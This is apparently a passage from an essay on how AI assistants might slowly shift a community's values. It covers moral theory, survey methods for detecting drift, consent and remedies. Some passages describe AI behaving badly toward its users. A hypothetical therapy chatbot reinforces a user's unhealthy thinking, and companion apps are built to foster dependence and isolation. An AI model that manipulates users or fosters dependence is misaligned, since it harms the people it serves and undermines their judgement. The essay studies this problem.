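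Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned in the right way, for instance with full information and without contradicting themselves. Residents' contentment with a change isn't enough to justify it, because they might not have done this reasoning. Constructivists disagree about whether the values people start with affect the result. Some, especially those influenced by Kant, think that anyone who reasons properly will reach the same basic principles, so drift could make people worse at seeing those principles but couldn't change them. Others think that we can only reason from the values we have. On this view, if AI changed those values, correct reasoning might lead to different conclusions, and a town with well-informed, consistent new values would not be mistaken.

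All of these theories accept that a contented population can be wrong about facts, or about what its own values require, and an investigator can look for those errors without settling metaethics first. The theories disagree about a population that has its facts right, reasons consistently and has come to care about different things. That case is the most worrying for anyone who fears slow drift, and no survey could settle how to judge it.

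Some AI theorists have hoped to avoid the problem by asking what people would want under ideal conditions. The best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", asks what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people [we] wished [we] were". Carroll and colleagues, who quote this definition, treat the proposal as a version of the privileged rule that uses values no real person could ever reach. Knowing more might undo Bob's conversion. But who we wish we were depends on what we already value, so two towns that began with different wishes could arrive at different ideals.

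### What we owe to earlier and later selves

Parfit asked whether we have reason to satisfy desires we no longer have. He imagined that as a young man he had wanted most of all to be a poet, and had wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Now older, he has lost the desire. Few people think he must start writing poems for the sake of his younger self, even if he had wanted to be a poet for decades.

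This counts against judging the town by its old values simply because people once held them. But some past values seem to have a stronger claim. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist plans to give the peasants the large estates he expects to inherit. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Many people think that she should refuse, or at least that she would wrong somebody by agreeing. Unlike the poet, the young socialist foresaw the change and rejected it in advance. His case also differs because the peasants have a stake in the outcome, so his wife could have good reason to refuse even if his earlier self had no authority over his later one.

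We might prefer to count the values a person holds at every stage of life. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of them in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Carroll and colleagues think this makes significant progress, but they point out that it is unclear how to choose the weights, and that someone who chose new weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

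Whether the AI should convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist depends on whether we count the standard of a self who would never exist if the AI left him alone. With the scores from Diana's identical example, Bob's original standard gives influence -100 and inaction +10, while his changed standard gives them +100 and -100. If both standards get equal weight, influence averages 0 and inaction averages -45, so the AI should convert him. If we keep the same weights but ignore the changed standard when he never acquires it, inaction scores 10 and influence still averages 0, so the AI should leave him alone.

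Pettigrew has also suggested a simpler test, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is beneficial. This is stricter than asking them only afterwards, when the nudge may have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test. Agreement at both times is good evidence that a change was all right, but a lack of it is much weaker evidence that a change was wrong. For example, slaveholders who later became abolitionists would not have agreed beforehand that the change in their views was good.

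### AI that keeps people as they are

AI could change people's values too little, although most worries about value drift are that it will change them too much. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants when he first signs up. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he would have come to question them on his own. The same could happen to a whole society. If people in a slaveholding country had built assistants to satisfy the values most free citizens held at the time, the assistants would have reassured anyone who was starting to have doubts about slavery.

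Limits on influence can help with this danger if they measure change from where the town was heading rather than where it started, because assistants that kept its figure at 70% would then count as having moved it. But the same limits would also stop an AI from speeding up an improvement. Suppose half of a population holds some prejudice, and without AI the share would fall to 40% over the next ten years. If AI brought it down to 20% instead, the difference would be 20 points, the same as AI's share of the change in the town.

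People judge the history of moral progress by the values it produced. A population whose values had become terrible might look back with equal satisfaction and describe its ancestors as backward. Our approval of past changes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that letting values change again would be good.

We can see what was wrong with slavery using values people held at the time, though, because enslaved people objected to it. An AI that gave everyone's existing values equal weight would have had a reason to oppose slavery, while one that followed the majority of citizens might have defended it. So for some moral changes, holding people to old values would obstruct progress mainly because someone had left out the values of those who were suffering. But the Indian widows who had learned to expect little might not have complained, and animals can't tell anyone what they think of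 farming. In those cases, people had to change their own values before they came to care.

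## How could slow value drift be measured, and traced to AI?

So far, we have assumed that we know how the town's values changed. A real council would need more than one method to find out whether residents' values had changed, whether AI had caused the change, and whether the survey question still meant the same thing to residents as it had twenty years earlier.

| Method | Did values change? | Did AI cause it? | Did the question keep its meaning? |
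|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated surveys of new samples** | Yes, for the town as a whole | No | No |
| **Repeated surveys of the same people** | Yes, and they show who changed | No | No |
| **Comparing more and less exposed groups** | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Trials that vary people's use of AI** | Yes, over months or a few years | Yes | No |
| **Checking related questions against each other** | No | No | Partly |
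| **Anchoring vignettes** | No | No | Partly |
| **Text archives** | Partly, going back long before AI | No | Partly |

### Changed minds and changed residents

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) notes that three decades later this view was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, dropped the question. Those averages don't show whether people who held the old view changed their minds, or died and were replaced by others who had never held it.

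Suppose a quarter of the town's residents die or leave over the twenty years, and the same number grow up or move in. At the start, 70% of both those who stay and those who don't would take a dilemma to another person. By the end, the share is 50% among those who stayed and 10% among the newcomers, so the town's figure is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40%. Of the 30-point fall, 0.75 × 20 = 15 points come from people who changed their minds, and 0.25 × 60 = 15 points come from newcomers replacing those who died or left.

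To separate the two, the council has to question the same people more than twice, because some answers vary at random. Kiley and Vaisey used 183 questions and scales from surveys that interviewed the same people three times over four years. Someone who has changed her mind for good by the second interview should repeat her new answer at the third. If the new answer was a slip or a passing mood, her third answer is as likely to match her first as her second. For example, 2,259 people said at all three interviews whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of these, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. About 129 would have kept the new answer at the third by chance, and 147 did, so only about 18 people showed signs of a lasting change.

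About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and lasting change was rare on most of the others. People changed more on gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time, and in habits that other people help to maintain, such as going to church.

Four years is a short time, though. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the average change was only about 0.07 of a standard deviation in ten years, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues). Its own analysis of 609 questions from five countries also found that adults often change, but usually not by much.

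The 20-point fall among residents who stayed is about 0.4 of a standard deviation in twenty years. That is nearly three times the usual pace, so it would be reasonable to look for an unusual cause. The council should calculate averages as well as using Kiley and Vaisey's method, which can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction.

If values change largely through newcomers, a survey that follows only the original residents will miss much of AI's influence. The council would have to keep adding young people to its sample. It would still have to estimate three effects from only two real variables, a problem Vaisey (2023) describes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*. A 20-year-old may confide in an AI because she is young, because everyone is doing it this year, or because she grew up with it. The figures alone can't separate these explanations, since her age is just the current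 year minus her year of birth. The distinction matters because she may grow out of a habit that comes from being young.

### Why yearly polls miss slow drift

Suppose the council polls a new random sample every year and compares the result with the previous year's. By the usual convention, it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To detect a change of size d in a share close to p, each poll needs about

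n = 7.85 × 2p(1 - p) / d²

people, where 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% targets. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point (d = 0.01) takes about 39,000 people per poll, and a change of ten points takes about 390. A change one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people.

A typical poll of 1,000 people would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the town's annual fall of 1.5 points. The council could run this poll every year for twenty years and truthfully report in most years that there had been no significant change since the year before. But two of these polls taken twenty years apart would almost certainly detect the total fall of 30 points.

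Yearly polls would still be useful if someone plotted them all on one graph. Questioning the same people each time also helps, because lasting differences between them cancel out. If the correlation between people's answers in successive years were 0.8, detecting a one-point change would take about 7,800 people instead of 39,000. The council can always make next year's poll bigger, but it can't go back and question people before they started confiding in AI, so a good baseline recorded now is more useful than frequent polling later.

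Surveys such as the General Social Survey hold baselines for many attitudes from before chatbots existed. A baseline for the town should cover residents' habits and also their standards, such as what they expect of a friend and whether they would be sorry if people stopped confiding in each other. It could also ask what they would think of a town where only 40% still confided in each other. Their answers would record how residents judged such a town before it had shaped their values.

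*Constructive Alignment* points out that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. Someone asked every year whom she confides in may start paying more attention to her friends. The council could check for this by comparing the answers of people it questions repeatedly with those of a new sample.

### Tracing the change to AI

We earlier supposed that the town's figure would have fallen to 60% without AI, but nobody can observe a town's alternative history. The council could instead find a similar town where few people use AI for advice. Suppose both towns start at 70%, and after twenty years the exposed town is at 40% and the less exposed one at 58%. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two falls:

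(70 - 40) - (70 - 58) = 18 points

This estimate combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If each came from a separate poll of 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 24 points.

The comparison assumes that without AI the two towns would have changed by the same amount. That might be false if people in the second town avoided AI because they were older or more religious. The assumption would be more plausible if records showed that the two towns had changed at similar rates for years before AI arrived.

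Even with well-matched towns, the estimate is too small if the second town absorbs the same culture. Its residents watch films in which people confide in machines, and some have cousins in the first town who no longer ring them for advice. Suppose the second town's figure would have fallen by only 4 points without AI. Then AI caused the other 8 points of its 12-point fall, and the true effect on the first town was 30 - 4 = 26 points. The comparison gives only 30 - 12 = 18 points because it also subtracts those 8. If AI changed both towns equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

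The comparison would instead exaggerate the effect if people in the second town were alarmed by what they saw in the first and made a point of confiding in each other.

A randomised trial avoids comparing unlike groups. The council could recruit residents who don't use AI for advice, give a random half of them free access to it for two years, and then ask everyone what they expect of their friends. Chen and Yang's experiment with foreign news suggests that many people might ignore the offer. If only half used the AI, and it shifted users' answers by 4 points, the average difference between the groups would be 2 points. The trial would then need four times as many people as it would if everyone used the AI.

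Trials can also suffer from spillover, since people in the two groups may be friends. The council could reduce this by randomising whole neighbourhoods or schools, though they would still share national media. A trial mostly measures how using AI affects one person while the surrounding culture stays much the same, and the effect could be quite different when everyone uses it. Two years is also too short for a new generation to grow up, and few parents would let researchers decide whether their children had access to AI for ten years. If schools introduced AI tutors at different times, researchers could compare their pupils as Cantoni and colleagues compared students with old and new textbooks.

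### Whether the question still means the same thing

Medical researchers have long had to deal with changes in what people's answers mean. Patients with a life-threatening disease often report that their quality of life is stable or even improving. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) discusses how such answers can arise from "response shift", which it defines as an observed change that is not fully explained by a change in the thing being measured.

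A common account, from Sprangers and Schwartz, describes three ways this can happen. In "recalibration", someone's internal scale changes. For example, a man rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then has an attack of kidney pain, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. In "reprioritisation", different things start to matter to someone, as when a person disabled by a car crash starts to care more about friendships than physical fitness. In "reconceptualisation", someone changes their idea of what the question is about, as when a person counts exhaustion as part of mental health after a period of depression.

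Doctors may regard all three as a nuisance because they want to know whether a treatment worked, but the council should be more interested in them. Reprioritisation is a change of values, and reconceptualisation happens if residents start counting an AI as a friend. If the council adjusted its results to remove every response shift, it could also remove the drift it was looking for.

One way to detect response shift is the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier state again using their present standards. Researchers introduced it in 1979, after participants in a programme to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that it had helped. They may have become stricter judges of themselves. But the then-test relies on memory, so it would be a poor choice for measuring a change over twenty years. Interviews aren't conclusive either.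 *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used qualitative methods, found that researchers inferred some response shift in all 14 but noted possible alternative explanations in 10.

Researchers can also test for "measurement invariance", which means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers at different times. Suppose the council asks five questions about how much residents value friendship. If people answer four of them as they used to but answer the fifth differently, the fifth has probably changed its meaning. This test works only if the other four have kept their meaning. If AI changed what residents meant by "friend" in all five questions, the answers could still relate to each other as they did before, and the test would miss the change.

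### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette gives everyone the same imaginary person to judge. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people had. All five lacked clean drinking water, but Alison, for instance, was supporting an opposition candidate who was about to win, while Moses couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

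King and colleagues then recorded where each respondent's rating of herself fell among her ratings of these people. This reversed the result and put the Mexicans ahead. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below even Moses.

The town's council could use this method if it had asked how readily residents would take a dilemma to another person, and if its 70% was the share who answered "readily" or "very readily". A vignette might describe Ben, who thinks about his divorce for two days and then rings a friend. At the start, most residents might say that Ben seeks help readily. Twenty years later, when they are used to an AI that replies in seconds, many might say that he seeks it reluctantly. A resident who has always done what Ben does might then call herself reluctant too, and she would drop out of the council's figure even though her behaviour hadn't changed.

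If the vignettes show that this sort of change explains 6 more points of the fall in the exposed town than in the other, 12 of the 18 points remain. The correction could also increase the estimate. If residents had come to count ringing a friend once a year as seeking help readily, the raw figures would have understated the fall.

The council should report the 6 points separately rather than discard them. They are evidence that residents have changed what they count as confiding readily, not that residents confide in people less. That shift is close to the change in standards that makes the reflexivity problem hard to detect.

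Vignettes depend on two assumptions: that people judge the imaginary person by the same standards they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that comparisons between countries violated them. Comparing a town with itself twenty years earlier may raise almost the same problem. The vignette should therefore describe what Ben does in plain detail and avoid words such as "close" or "support", whose meanings could shift.

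Vignettes may also be unreliable for following people over time. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked 100 patients to rate the same imaginary patients twice, three to six months apart. Individuals' ratings changed a lot, but mostly in no consistent direction. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, by contrast, found only small changes within patients. Random changes matter less when studying a town than a single patient, because they tend to cancel out in a large sample. King and colleagues' statistical model also lets researchers use vignettes with only some respondents, or in only some years, which reduces the cost.

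### What people wrote before

If nobody recorded a baseline, old texts may provide a partial one. Researchers can train a program to represent each word as a point in a mathematical space, based on the words that appear near it. If "friend" moved away from "brother" and towards "app" from one decade of local newspapers to another, that would suggest the meaning of "friend" had changed, and the council could allow for that when interpreting its survey answers.

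Texts can also help separate the effects of generations from the effects of events. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. For 54.7% of the variation explained by time, an author's year of birth was a better explanation than the book's year of publication. Authors' writing did change during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged.

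Published writers are not typical residents, though, and what people write is only indirect evidence of what they value. AI wrote some of the text in recent archives, so residents' letters to the newspaper might sound quite different even if their thinking had not changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* also argues that as AI describes a culture more precisely, researchers may get worse at predicting where it is going, because the same technology is now changing that culture.

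### An index of human influence

Sahoo proposes measuring people's influence on culture directly, with a "Cultural Human Influence Index". In simplified notation, it is

H = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1.

- **Production (P)** is 1 minus AI's share of the attention people give to cultural works, with more weight on the kinds of work a community thinks important.
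- **Selection (S)** is the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight on channels that reach more people.
- **Participation (R)** is the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by the time they spend interacting with either people or AI.
- **Diversity (D)** is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, with a maximum of 1. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly across languages, styles and values.

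Suppose the town begins with P = 0.8, S = 0.5, R = 0.9 and D = 0.6. Residents then spend much more time with AI, so R falls to 0.6, but the AI's output becomes more varied, so D rises to 0.9. With equal weights, the index is 0.70 before and after. If R has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the index falls from 0.82 to 0.64. Whether the town seems to have lost anything can therefore depend on the weights.

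Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights, with guaranteed seats for minority communities. This is fairer than letting officials or AI companies set them, but the members' values may drift too. An assembly that had grown used to AI companions might decide that participation mattered less, and the index would rise even though nothing had improved. The town could publish results under both the original and the current weights to show how much of a change came from the new weights.

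The index mostly measures how much of culture people produce, select and take part in, which is different from agency. A town where everyone read propaganda written and selected by human officials would score 1 on both production and selection. A resident who used AI to write a song about her late brother might lower the production score, even though she had said exactly what she wanted. Participation is the most relevant part for the town, but it is measured in hours, and a person can spend every evening with friends and still take every serious decision to an AI. None of the four parts shows whether residents could change course if they wanted to.

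Participation could still be a useful measure of exposure, because it would help researchers decide which towns to compare. Measuring it would not be easy, since Sahoo's method combines surveys with logs from people's devices. Sahoo only proposes the index and does not calculate it for any real place.

Sahoo also suggests that a regulator should investigate if any part of the index falls by more than a set number of points in twelve months, and claims that this would keep cultural harms from spreading undetected for more than a year. But this rule would miss slow drift, as would any limit on the change in a single year.

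### When everyone agrees on the figures

Suppose the council does all this well, and its members agree that AI caused 12 points of the fall. One councillor grew up in a family where everyone gossiped, and she thinks residents are better off with an adviser who keeps secrets. Another thinks a town is worse off when its people no longer hear each other's troubles. They could research whether residents are lonelier and whether the AI's advice is any good, but they couldn't settle by measurement whether the change was bad.

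## What can consent justify once preferences have been shaped?

The councillors who disagree about whether the town's change was bad could put the question to a vote. But most residents now approve of confiding in an AI, and the AI may have helped to produce that approval. What a vote could settle depends on the purpose of people's agreement, which varies with what they are agreeing to.

A woman who subscribes to a companion app consents to things that would otherwise wrong her, such as the company storing her confessions. When she first agrees, she hasn't used the app, so it can't have caused her to agree, but she also has little idea how two years of use will affect her. After two years she knows the app well, but it may have changed what she wants. So she may never be both informed about the app and unaffected by it when she agrees to pay. She also can't consent on behalf of her brother,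 whom she now calls less often.

Suppose a council wants to close its advice centre and pay for an AI adviser instead. A majority vote would give it the authority to do so even if the majority was mistaken. The vote would also confer that authority whatever had shaped the voters' preferences, since every electorate's preferences have been shaped by something. But the vote is weaker evidence that the policy is good if the policy created its own support. If 45% of residents favoured the AI adviser before a five-year trial and 55% favoured it afterwards, some of those who changed their minds may have learned that it works, while others may just have lost the habit of asking anyone else.

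People's acceptance of their institutions is vaguer. Nobody formally agrees to a town's schools and courts, so we infer acceptance from the fact that people go along with them and bring up their children to do the same. Those institutions have also had decades to shape the people who accept them, as East Germany's did.

### Power that forms desires

*Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) debates whether power always belongs to someone. Lukes, a sociologist, distinguishes three ways of dominating people. A landlord, for example, might defeat his tenants in an open dispute, keep their complaint off the council's agenda, or influence what they want and believe so that they never complain. The third way is hard to observe, so Lukes infers it from what the tenants would have thought and done without the landlord's influence, if they had followed their "real" interests. Critics called the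 idea of real interests unscientific or arrogantly paternalist. But if Lukes is right that power can work this way, the tenants' consent may be an effect of the landlord's power, so he can't use it to show that he has done them no harm.

Lukes thinks that calling people powerful partly means holding them responsible, even for effects they didn't intend or that came from their failure to act. An official who could relieve a housing shortage and does nothing has power over the people without homes, even if she doesn't see the shortage as a problem. By this standard, a company has power over its users if it could make its companion app less isolating and doesn't. But if the town changed because thousands of people made separate choices that nobody could have coordinated, Lukes would call the cause a social structure rather than power.

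Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, thinks this leaves out too much. Housing markets in older American cities disadvantage poor people and racial minorities partly through the uncoordinated choices of renters, buyers and lenders. Society still created the resulting constraints and can often change them. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), Hayward judges power relations by how far they enable the people affected to help reshape them. Her test is close to asking whether the town's residents could still change course, and the council can apply it without finding a culprit.

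Hayward and Lukes agree that people can share political responsibility for an outcome that none of them is to blame for. People can also benefit from a structure without doing anything. Abizadeh's example is men in patriarchal societies, who often get what they want because social norms dispose others to defer to them. An AI company could likewise profit from a town where people had forgotten how to listen, even if it had done nothing to make them forget. The company wouldn't be guilty, but its profit would be a good reason not to let it decide whether the change was an improvement.

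### Acceptance that doesn't count

The philosopher Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state owes its subjects a justification that goes beyond its ability to force them. Some people may accept its justification only because the state trained them to. Under his "critical theory principle", their acceptance doesn't count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced it. Williams adds that a state may owe a justification even to people who haven't asked for one, since it may have drilled them into accepting its power.

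Williams thinks the principle is sound but admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power. Pupils learn arithmetic because the state makes them go to school, and nobody thinks this discredits arithmetic. In the earlier *Truth and Truthfulness*, he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Pupils would keep their belief in arithmetic, because they can check it for themselves and their teachers would have little reason to teach it if it were false. They might give up the belief that their rulers deserve to rule if they had only the rulers' word for it, since the rulers would teach this whether or not it was true. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, takes Williams to be asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force.

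It is less clear what Williams's principle implies when nobody holds the power that shaped people. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. The insiders come to feel that the ruler is like them, and accept the ruler's authority only for that reason. State power produced their acceptance, so Williams's principle discounts it. But Aytac denies that the ruler dominates the insiders, because the ruler used that power against the outsiders and may sincerely share the insiders' bias. Similarly, a police officer who arrests an attacker may make a neighbour feel safer without coercing the neighbour. Aytac would discount people's acceptance only if the power that produced it was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over them.

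AI companies don't force the town's residents to confide in their products, and the companies' staff live in the same culture and may have changed in the same way. So the residents' approval still counts under Aytac's version of the principle. But he is writing only about the legitimacy of states, and he accepts that markets and social norms might dominate people in a broader sense.

Williams's principle can identify a wrong, when someone relies on consent they produced. It can also identify poor evidence, whether or not anyone is responsible. A thermometer next to a radiator misleads people even if nobody put it there on purpose. If no one controlled the change in the town, the council has nobody to accuse of manufacturing consent, but it still can't treat residents' approval as good evidence that the change was an improvement.

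### Voting against your own habits

In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that democracies need not take people's preferences as given. Laws help form those preferences, so a government that uses the preferences to justify the laws is reasoning in a circle. He described three kinds of cases in which a government may override people's day-to-day choices. People may share aspirations that their habits don't reflect, as when they vote to fund serious television and then watch comedies. They may have adapted their preferences to unjust limits on their opportunities. Or a habit or addiction may leave them worse off over time.

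The town's residents could vote to keep the advice centre open even though most of them will ask an AI for advice tonight. This wouldn't be hypocritical, since they may want the town to have good listeners without wanting to phone one at midnight. But such votes protect the town only while residents' aspirations change more slowly than their habits.

Theories that base a constitution on agreement have a similar problem. The economist Viktor Vanberg thinks markets and governments both get their legitimacy from voluntary agreement, and that people's choices should count if voluntary and informed. He accepts that preferences change, but argues that people can still only choose using the preferences they have now, though experts can give them better information.

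But information may not be enough. In a 2013 study by Halpern and colleagues, terminally ill patients chose between care that would keep them comfortable and care that would prolong their lives. When the form had comfort ticked in advance, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither option was ticked and 43% when life-prolonging care was ticked. The researchers then told patients that the defaults had been set at random and let them change their answers. Only two of the 132 patients switched, though if the three groups were equal in size, about 15 would have had to switch to bring the other two groups into line with the one that had no default.

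Another economist, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, thinks we can accept preferences that other people have influenced, so long as the influences compete and none has a monopoly. This test is useful, but counting companies would be a poor way to apply it, because ten rival companion apps may all push people towards solitude if they all earn more from longer conversations. Von Weizsäcker also asks whether people would want to go back after a series of changes. If, as he thinks, people tend to prefer what they are used to, almost any slow change, good or bad, might pass this test.

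Beck has proposed that when someone's preferences conflict, we could trust the one that fits best with her other attitudes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that this won't work for large-scale interventions, because they probably change the other attitudes too. The same would be true of twenty years of AI in every part of life.

### Deciding before values change

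Sahoo thinks governance based on consent fails in this case, and wants people to make the important decisions early. Permanent citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, would set out their communities' values in mandates that regulators had to follow. Courts could review the mandates to protect fundamental rights. A mandate covering several communities would need a supermajority, and a community whose values conflicted with it could opt out.

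An assembly considering companion apps might worry about emotional dependence, or about young people no longer seeking advice from their elders. In response, regulators could ban designs that exploit loneliness and require apps to refer dependent users to human help. Companies would have to show that a new kind of AI was culturally safe before releasing it. Sahoo also proposes an international body with votes weighted by cultural diversity rather than wealth. It would encourage countries to recognise each other's standards and could recommend suspending high-risk uses of AI.

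Sahoo proves that a new kind of AI causes no cultural disempowerment while an assembly is reviewing it, but this is true only because nobody is using the AI yet. Sahoo also offers a proof that a minimum level of diversity would stop AI-made culture from becoming a monoculture. But the minimum depends on the diversity of human-made culture, so it falls if that culture becomes less diverse. Suppose a society's human-made culture has eight equally common styles, which is 3 bits of Shannon entropy, and AI's output must be at least 80% as diverse. The minimum is then 2.4 bits, equivalent to about five equally common styles. If human culture shrinks to four styles, or 2 bits, the minimum falls to 1.6 bits, equivalent to about three. Sahoo acknowledges that assemblies would have to adjust the minimum if AI made human culture less diverse.

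If AI had already changed what the assemblies' members wanted, their mandates could make the change permanent. Sahoo answers that the assemblies would decide about each kind of AI before it was released. This could work for a new kind of AI, but people have been confiding in chatbots for several years, so even the first assembly would include some who were used to it. Guaranteed seats for minority communities would help if those communities used AI less than everyone else.

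Sahoo also accepts that an assembly might fairly decide to embrace AI in ways that speed up disempowerment. The framework would require respecting that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, which Sahoo calls a "genuine tension without clean resolution". This seems reasonable, but it means that people's consent keeps its authority even when we have reason to doubt their judgement.

### What other remedies assume

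A community could instead bind itself now and set a date for the commitment to expire. Suppose an assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot at the start of the town's twenty years, votes on whether to require the council to keep the advice centre open. The mandate needs 67 votes and gets 70, because members who confide in people vote for it and the rest vote against. A new assembly meets every 18 months. If each one must renew the mandate with 67 votes, the second will barely do so, but the third, three years in, will let it lapse because only about 65 members will support it. If the mandate instead stands until 67 members vote to repeal it, it will last the full twenty years, even though 60 members will want to repeal it by the end.

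The expiry rule therefore determines whether the centre survives. If the council sets a short expiry date, it trusts later residents to judge well enough, whereas making the commitment permanent means assuming that the first residents knew best. The council could compromise with a commitment that lasts ten years and then needs a simple majority to continue. This would slow a fast change without letting one generation decide for the next.

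Regular reviews against people's earlier judgements would not bind anyone. Before each vote, the council could publish the reasons residents originally gave for wanting the centre and ask the centre's opponents to respond to them. If residents had wanted the centre because they needed somewhere to go at night, and the AI now met that need, that reason would no longer apply. If they had said that listening to neighbours made them better neighbours, the availability of a cheaper AI adviser would not address that reason. These reviews depend on the residents' words still meaning the same thing, and on people reading them with some sympathy.

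Protecting people's ability to opt out and to live differently doesn't require anyone to decide which values are right. The council would keep the centre open for the residents who still want it, and would not interfere with communities that rely on their elders. This assumes that the majority will keep paying. If the centre costs £200,000 a year and has 4,000 visits, each visit costs £50. If visits fall to 1,000, each costs £200, and the centre looks wasteful even though it has by then become one of the last places to talk to a person.

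The remedy that assumes least is to give control of the assessment to people who don't profit from the change. It assumes only that financial interests tend to bias people. An AI company could still give evidence, but it wouldn't choose the baseline, write the survey or decide which results to publish. It also couldn't offer its users' ratings as proof of consent, since Claude's users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than average. The same rule should apply to officials who would save money by closing the advice centre.

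### The case against intervening

A resident might approve of an AI that helped her through a divorce her friends were tired of hearing about. If the council tells her that her approval doesn't count because the AI may have caused it, she can't rebut this by defending the AI, because the council will treat anything she says in the AI's favour as further evidence of its influence. But she could fairly reply that the town also shaped the councillors' love of long talks with neighbours, so their preference shouldn't count either.

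This is the strongest form of the paternalism objection, and it defeats any policy that ignores what contented people say. It is less persuasive against policies that leave her free to use the AI. Keeping the advice centre open doesn't insult her, and neither does stopping the company from hiding research about the AI's effects. Adults also have a stronger claim to be left alone than companies do, so a rule about what a company may optimise for needs less justification than a rule about whom residents may confide in.

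A second danger is that interventions will entrench present values, including terrible ones. If the United States had drawn assemblies by lot in 1972 to protect American values from television, many members would have supported a ban on interracial marriage and wanted to keep sympathetic portrayals of interracial couples off the screen. Some would probably have described this as protecting their culture from an outside influence. Sahoo recognises that asking what a community values can freeze a culture whose members disagree, and that organised interests could capture an assembly. Renewing the mandates regularly would help keep the culture from freezing but would also let values drift again.

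Governments could also use the worry about value drift to justify censorship. The Beijing students who read foreign news came to trust their government less and to care more about democracy. A censor could accurately describe this as a foreign technology changing young people's values in ways they hadn't planned. Any office that approves new forms of culture before release would have to decide which such changes to prevent, and it would probably be reluctant to approve influences that made people distrust it.

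These objections seem decisive against requiring approval for cultural products in general, and they make binding mandates about values risky. They are much weaker against independent assessment, public records of earlier judgements and support for people who want an alternative. But these more cautious remedies would also do less. If nearly everyone's values had changed and nobody wanted the alternatives, the remedies would give residents good evidence of what had happened but would not stop it.

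China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, are more interventionist. The final wording may differ, but the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or make them dependent. It also required an easy way to leave and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A company that built an app to replace a woman's friends could not defend itself under such a rule by saying she had agreed to it.

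The same draft told providers to use training data consistent with "core socialist values", so it would have limited companies' influence on what people value while adding to the state's. If Chinese users later said they approved of the values their AI companions expressed, Williams's principle would give us a more direct reason to question their approval than it does in the town, because a coercive power would have helped to produce it.
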